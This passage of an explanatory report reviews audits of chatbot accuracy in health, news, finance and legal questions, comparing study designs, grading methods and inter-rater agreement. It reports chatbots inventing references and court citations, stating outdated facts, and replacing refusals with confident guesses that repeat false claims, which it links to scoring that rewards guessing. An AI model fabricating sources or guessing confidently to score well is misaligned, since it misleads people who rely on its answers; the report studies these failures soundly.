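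*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that newer models still invented references. The share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which limits how many it could invent but leaves users with little to check.

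Audits from the second half of 2026 mostly use real search terms. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* (Luo, Cao and Ding, 2026) reports two senior urologists' grades for 60 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity, all collected on 1 July. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) submitted 11 unedited searches about a wrist injury to chatbots including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and concluded that the answers were not transparent or readable enough.

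These newer audits measure presentation more than accuracy. Many use DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging written information about treatments, or similar scales that give credit for things like naming sources, though a well-referenced page can still repeat an outdated finding. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* that differences in such scores do not establish greater factual accuracy.

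### News in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest international audits of chatbots' answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen for difficulty. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

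They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. An answer could have several faults:

| Type of fault | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Sources missing, wrong or not supporting the claim | 31% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% |
| Too little context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall figure, which would have been about 34% without it. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. Counting only accuracy problems, the four assistants had similar rates, from 18% to 22%.

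Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, where the toll had kept changing. Outdated facts were among the most common errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot even gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. People had written about Francis as pope for twelve years and about Leo as pope for only a few weeks, so access to search did not always correct the more familiar answer.

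Gemini also made the opposite mistake. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it called this a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. An assistant that is good at rejecting myths can wrongly reject a surprising but real event.

The BBC had run a smaller audit with answers from December 2024. Among BBC answers only, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with inaccuracies from 31% to 25%. The two audits aren't directly comparable, because the second had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which probably helped the assistants, but used free versions, while the first had mostly used paid ones.

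The graders worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the assistants were summarising, and the EBU campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies. Hiding the assistants' names makes the comparison between them fairer but would not correct any general tendency to mark AI harshly.

The EBU (2025) described the study as the second round and hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

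A newer study suggests that accuracy now differs more between chatbots. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of answers overall. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had the best average score for source quality despite its high error rate, so good sources did not guarantee accurate answers. However, the answers were graded by an AI model that experts helped to build, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. AI judges of this kind can be stricter than experts.

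### Asking before and after a fact check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested whether publishing a fact check changes what chatbots tell people. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were investigating and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before the article came out and again afterwards.

In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 from before it published the relevant fact check and six from after. Some entries cover several models. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window was real, then corrected themselves once the fact check was online. Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. The sixth was a new error by Grok, which stopped attributing an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was the mayor of New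 York.

Some corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is good evidence that the checks influenced them. Chance or other news coverage could explain the other corrections, and these explanations can't be ruled out without a comparison group of claims that had no published check. Full Fact also doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors.

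Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But one of the three Gemini models, 3.1 Pro, was from the newest generation, and it made several of the errors. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images, which matters because most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. These errors are also weak evidence about popular misconceptions, because a new fake image may have almost no text about it, true or false.

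NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on false claims that are already circulating. Chatbots repeated these claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025). According to the EBU report, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero over the same period, as they began to search the web. If all the other answers were correct, the share of correct answers rose from 51% to 65%. Chatbots had replaced refusals with a mixture of right and wrong answers, much as Kalai and colleagues would expect when scoring rewards guessing. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate of repeated false claims at just over 28% in January, but each test uses only ten claims, so one or two unusually difficult ones could change the rate considerably.

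### The same questions every day

In its next project, Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. This is one of the few direct tests of whether recent commercial models repeat false beliefs.

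The chatbots had more trouble with facts that had changed. The test began in mid-July 2026 and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly asylum support payment as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Several models gave the right year for England's last major football trophy on some days and the wrong year on others.

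Gemini also made a mistake that frequency in the training text would not explain. When asked how many people had crossed to Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it took the total reported on 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 to get 12,210. The subtraction was right, but the result included arrivals on 1 August. Gemini could have quoted the official figure instead.

Auditors who ask each question only once would miss day-to-day changes in a chatbot's answers. These changes also complicate before-and-after tests, because an answer that improves after a fact check might have improved anyway.

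### Financial answers with one thing missing

In a September 2026 study, Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers, put 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax to 18 models, five times each. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that 43% of answers from the 17 models still in use passed. The pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

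To pass, an answer had to include every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so it could fail without containing anything false. If a question has ten such points and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass 43% of the time.

Omissions and other incomplete answers made up 55.5% of the failures, invented rules 6.1%, and outdated guidance 2.3%. If each failed answer counts once, invented rules appeared in about 3.5% of all answers and outdated guidance in about 1.3%. Those rates still matter for someone planning a pension, but they are far below the headline failure rate of 57%. Saturn's business gives it an interest in showing that consumers can't rely on general chatbots.

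### False citations in court

Lawyers can check a citation by looking up the case, but false citations still reach the courts. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, note fabricated citations in filings by people representing themselves, and invented material in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026. Counting such cases could not give an error rate, because nobody counts the filings in which AI caused no problem or the false citations that someone removed in time.

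Lou and Shin cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time when asked about US federal court cases. They acknowledge that models have improved greatly since then.

The results of an audit can depend on who writes the test questions. Legal benchmarks present the relevant facts in order, in a lawyer's terms. People without lawyers may bury the important fact in a long story, leave it out or start from a mistaken idea of the law. About three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer. When Lou and Shin rewrote exam questions to resemble what such people write, three models performed worse. An audit that uses carefully worded questions may therefore overestimate how well chatbots perform, whereas the *BMJ Open* questions may have led to an underestimate.

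### Chatbots compared with professionals

*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* graded experts' and chatbots' answers about weight-loss surgery on the same scale. Graders marked 17.3% of the experts' answers as incorrect, compared with 5.4% of the chatbots'. They marked 9.8% of the experts' answers as potentially harmful or misleading, compared with about 2.7% of the chatbots'. They marked none of the answers from ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as incorrect, but 12.5% of Llama's.

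An answer that left out key information counted as incorrect, which favours longer answers. This rule can't easily explain the difference in harmful or misleading answers. The experts may have been less careful than they would be with their own patients, but patients also get hurried answers in real life.

In an earlier study, *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions*, reviewers graded 13 pairs of answers, one from the US National Cancer Institute and one from ChatGPT, without knowing which was which. They rated the institute's answers as accurate 100% of the time and ChatGPT's 96.9%. The questions came from the institute's public page on cancer myths, so ChatGPT may have been trained on the institute's answers. Even so, a patient who asked ChatGPT about one of these myths in 2023 would nearly always have received an accurate answer.

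Some studies use professionals' judgments as the answer key, so a chatbot cannot outperform them. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact's fact-checkers had given to more than 6,000 political claims. A model that disagreed with PolitiFact was marked wrong even if its rating was defensible. Carefully selected evidence improved the results.

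### Differences in design

The audits differ too much for anyone to rank medicine, news and finance by their headline figures.

| Audit | Questions | Grading | Models | Human answers graded too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Open* | 50, designed to invite errors | Two experts per subject | Early 2025 | No |
| EBU and BBC | 30, from audience searches | 271 journalists | Free versions, mid-2025 | No |
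| Full Fact, before and after | One for each claim under investigation | Fact-checkers | Developer versions, 2026 | No |
| Full Fact, daily | 22 factual and civic questions | Fact-checkers and data scientists | Mid-2026 | No |
| Saturn | 121 about money | Every required point must be present | Free and paid, 2026 | No |
| Weight-loss surgery | Patient education | Errors and omissions | GPT-4 and older or similar | Yes |
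| Cancer myths | 13 from a public list | Experts who did not know the source | ChatGPT, 2023 | Yes |

The chatbots' access to search also varied. The EBU chose assistants that could search, while Tiller and colleagues describe chatbots as working without live data by default. Full Fact used developer access, but some answers cited Full Fact's articles, so at least some of those models could search. A wrong answer from a system that searches may repeat an error from a retrieved page.

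Agreement between graders is harder to compare than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement between two graders, pₒ, for the agreement that chance would produce, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two reviewers grade 100 answers. Each calls 97 accurate and three inaccurate, but they pick different answers as inaccurate, so they agree on 94. Chance alone would produce 94.2% agreement (0.97² + 0.03²), so kappa is −0.03. If each reviewer had instead called half the answers inaccurate, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

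In the cancer myth study, agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa, was −0.03. The value is this low mostly because the reviewers called few answers inaccurate, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed on which answers were wrong.

Experts seem to agree more when they have clear criteria. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers used predefined criteria to grade 300 answers about nerve pain from diabetes. Their agreement on safety was 0.874 on a version of kappa for several graders. Agreement among experts judging news claims was only 0.39 on a similar scale.

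In the EBU study, journalists graded an average of about ten answers each. The organisers provided training and examples, and project teams checked every significant problem a journalist reported. That would remove unfounded complaints but could miss errors the journalist had overlooked. The report describes these checks but gives no measure of agreement between journalists, so differences between countries may partly reflect differences between newsrooms.
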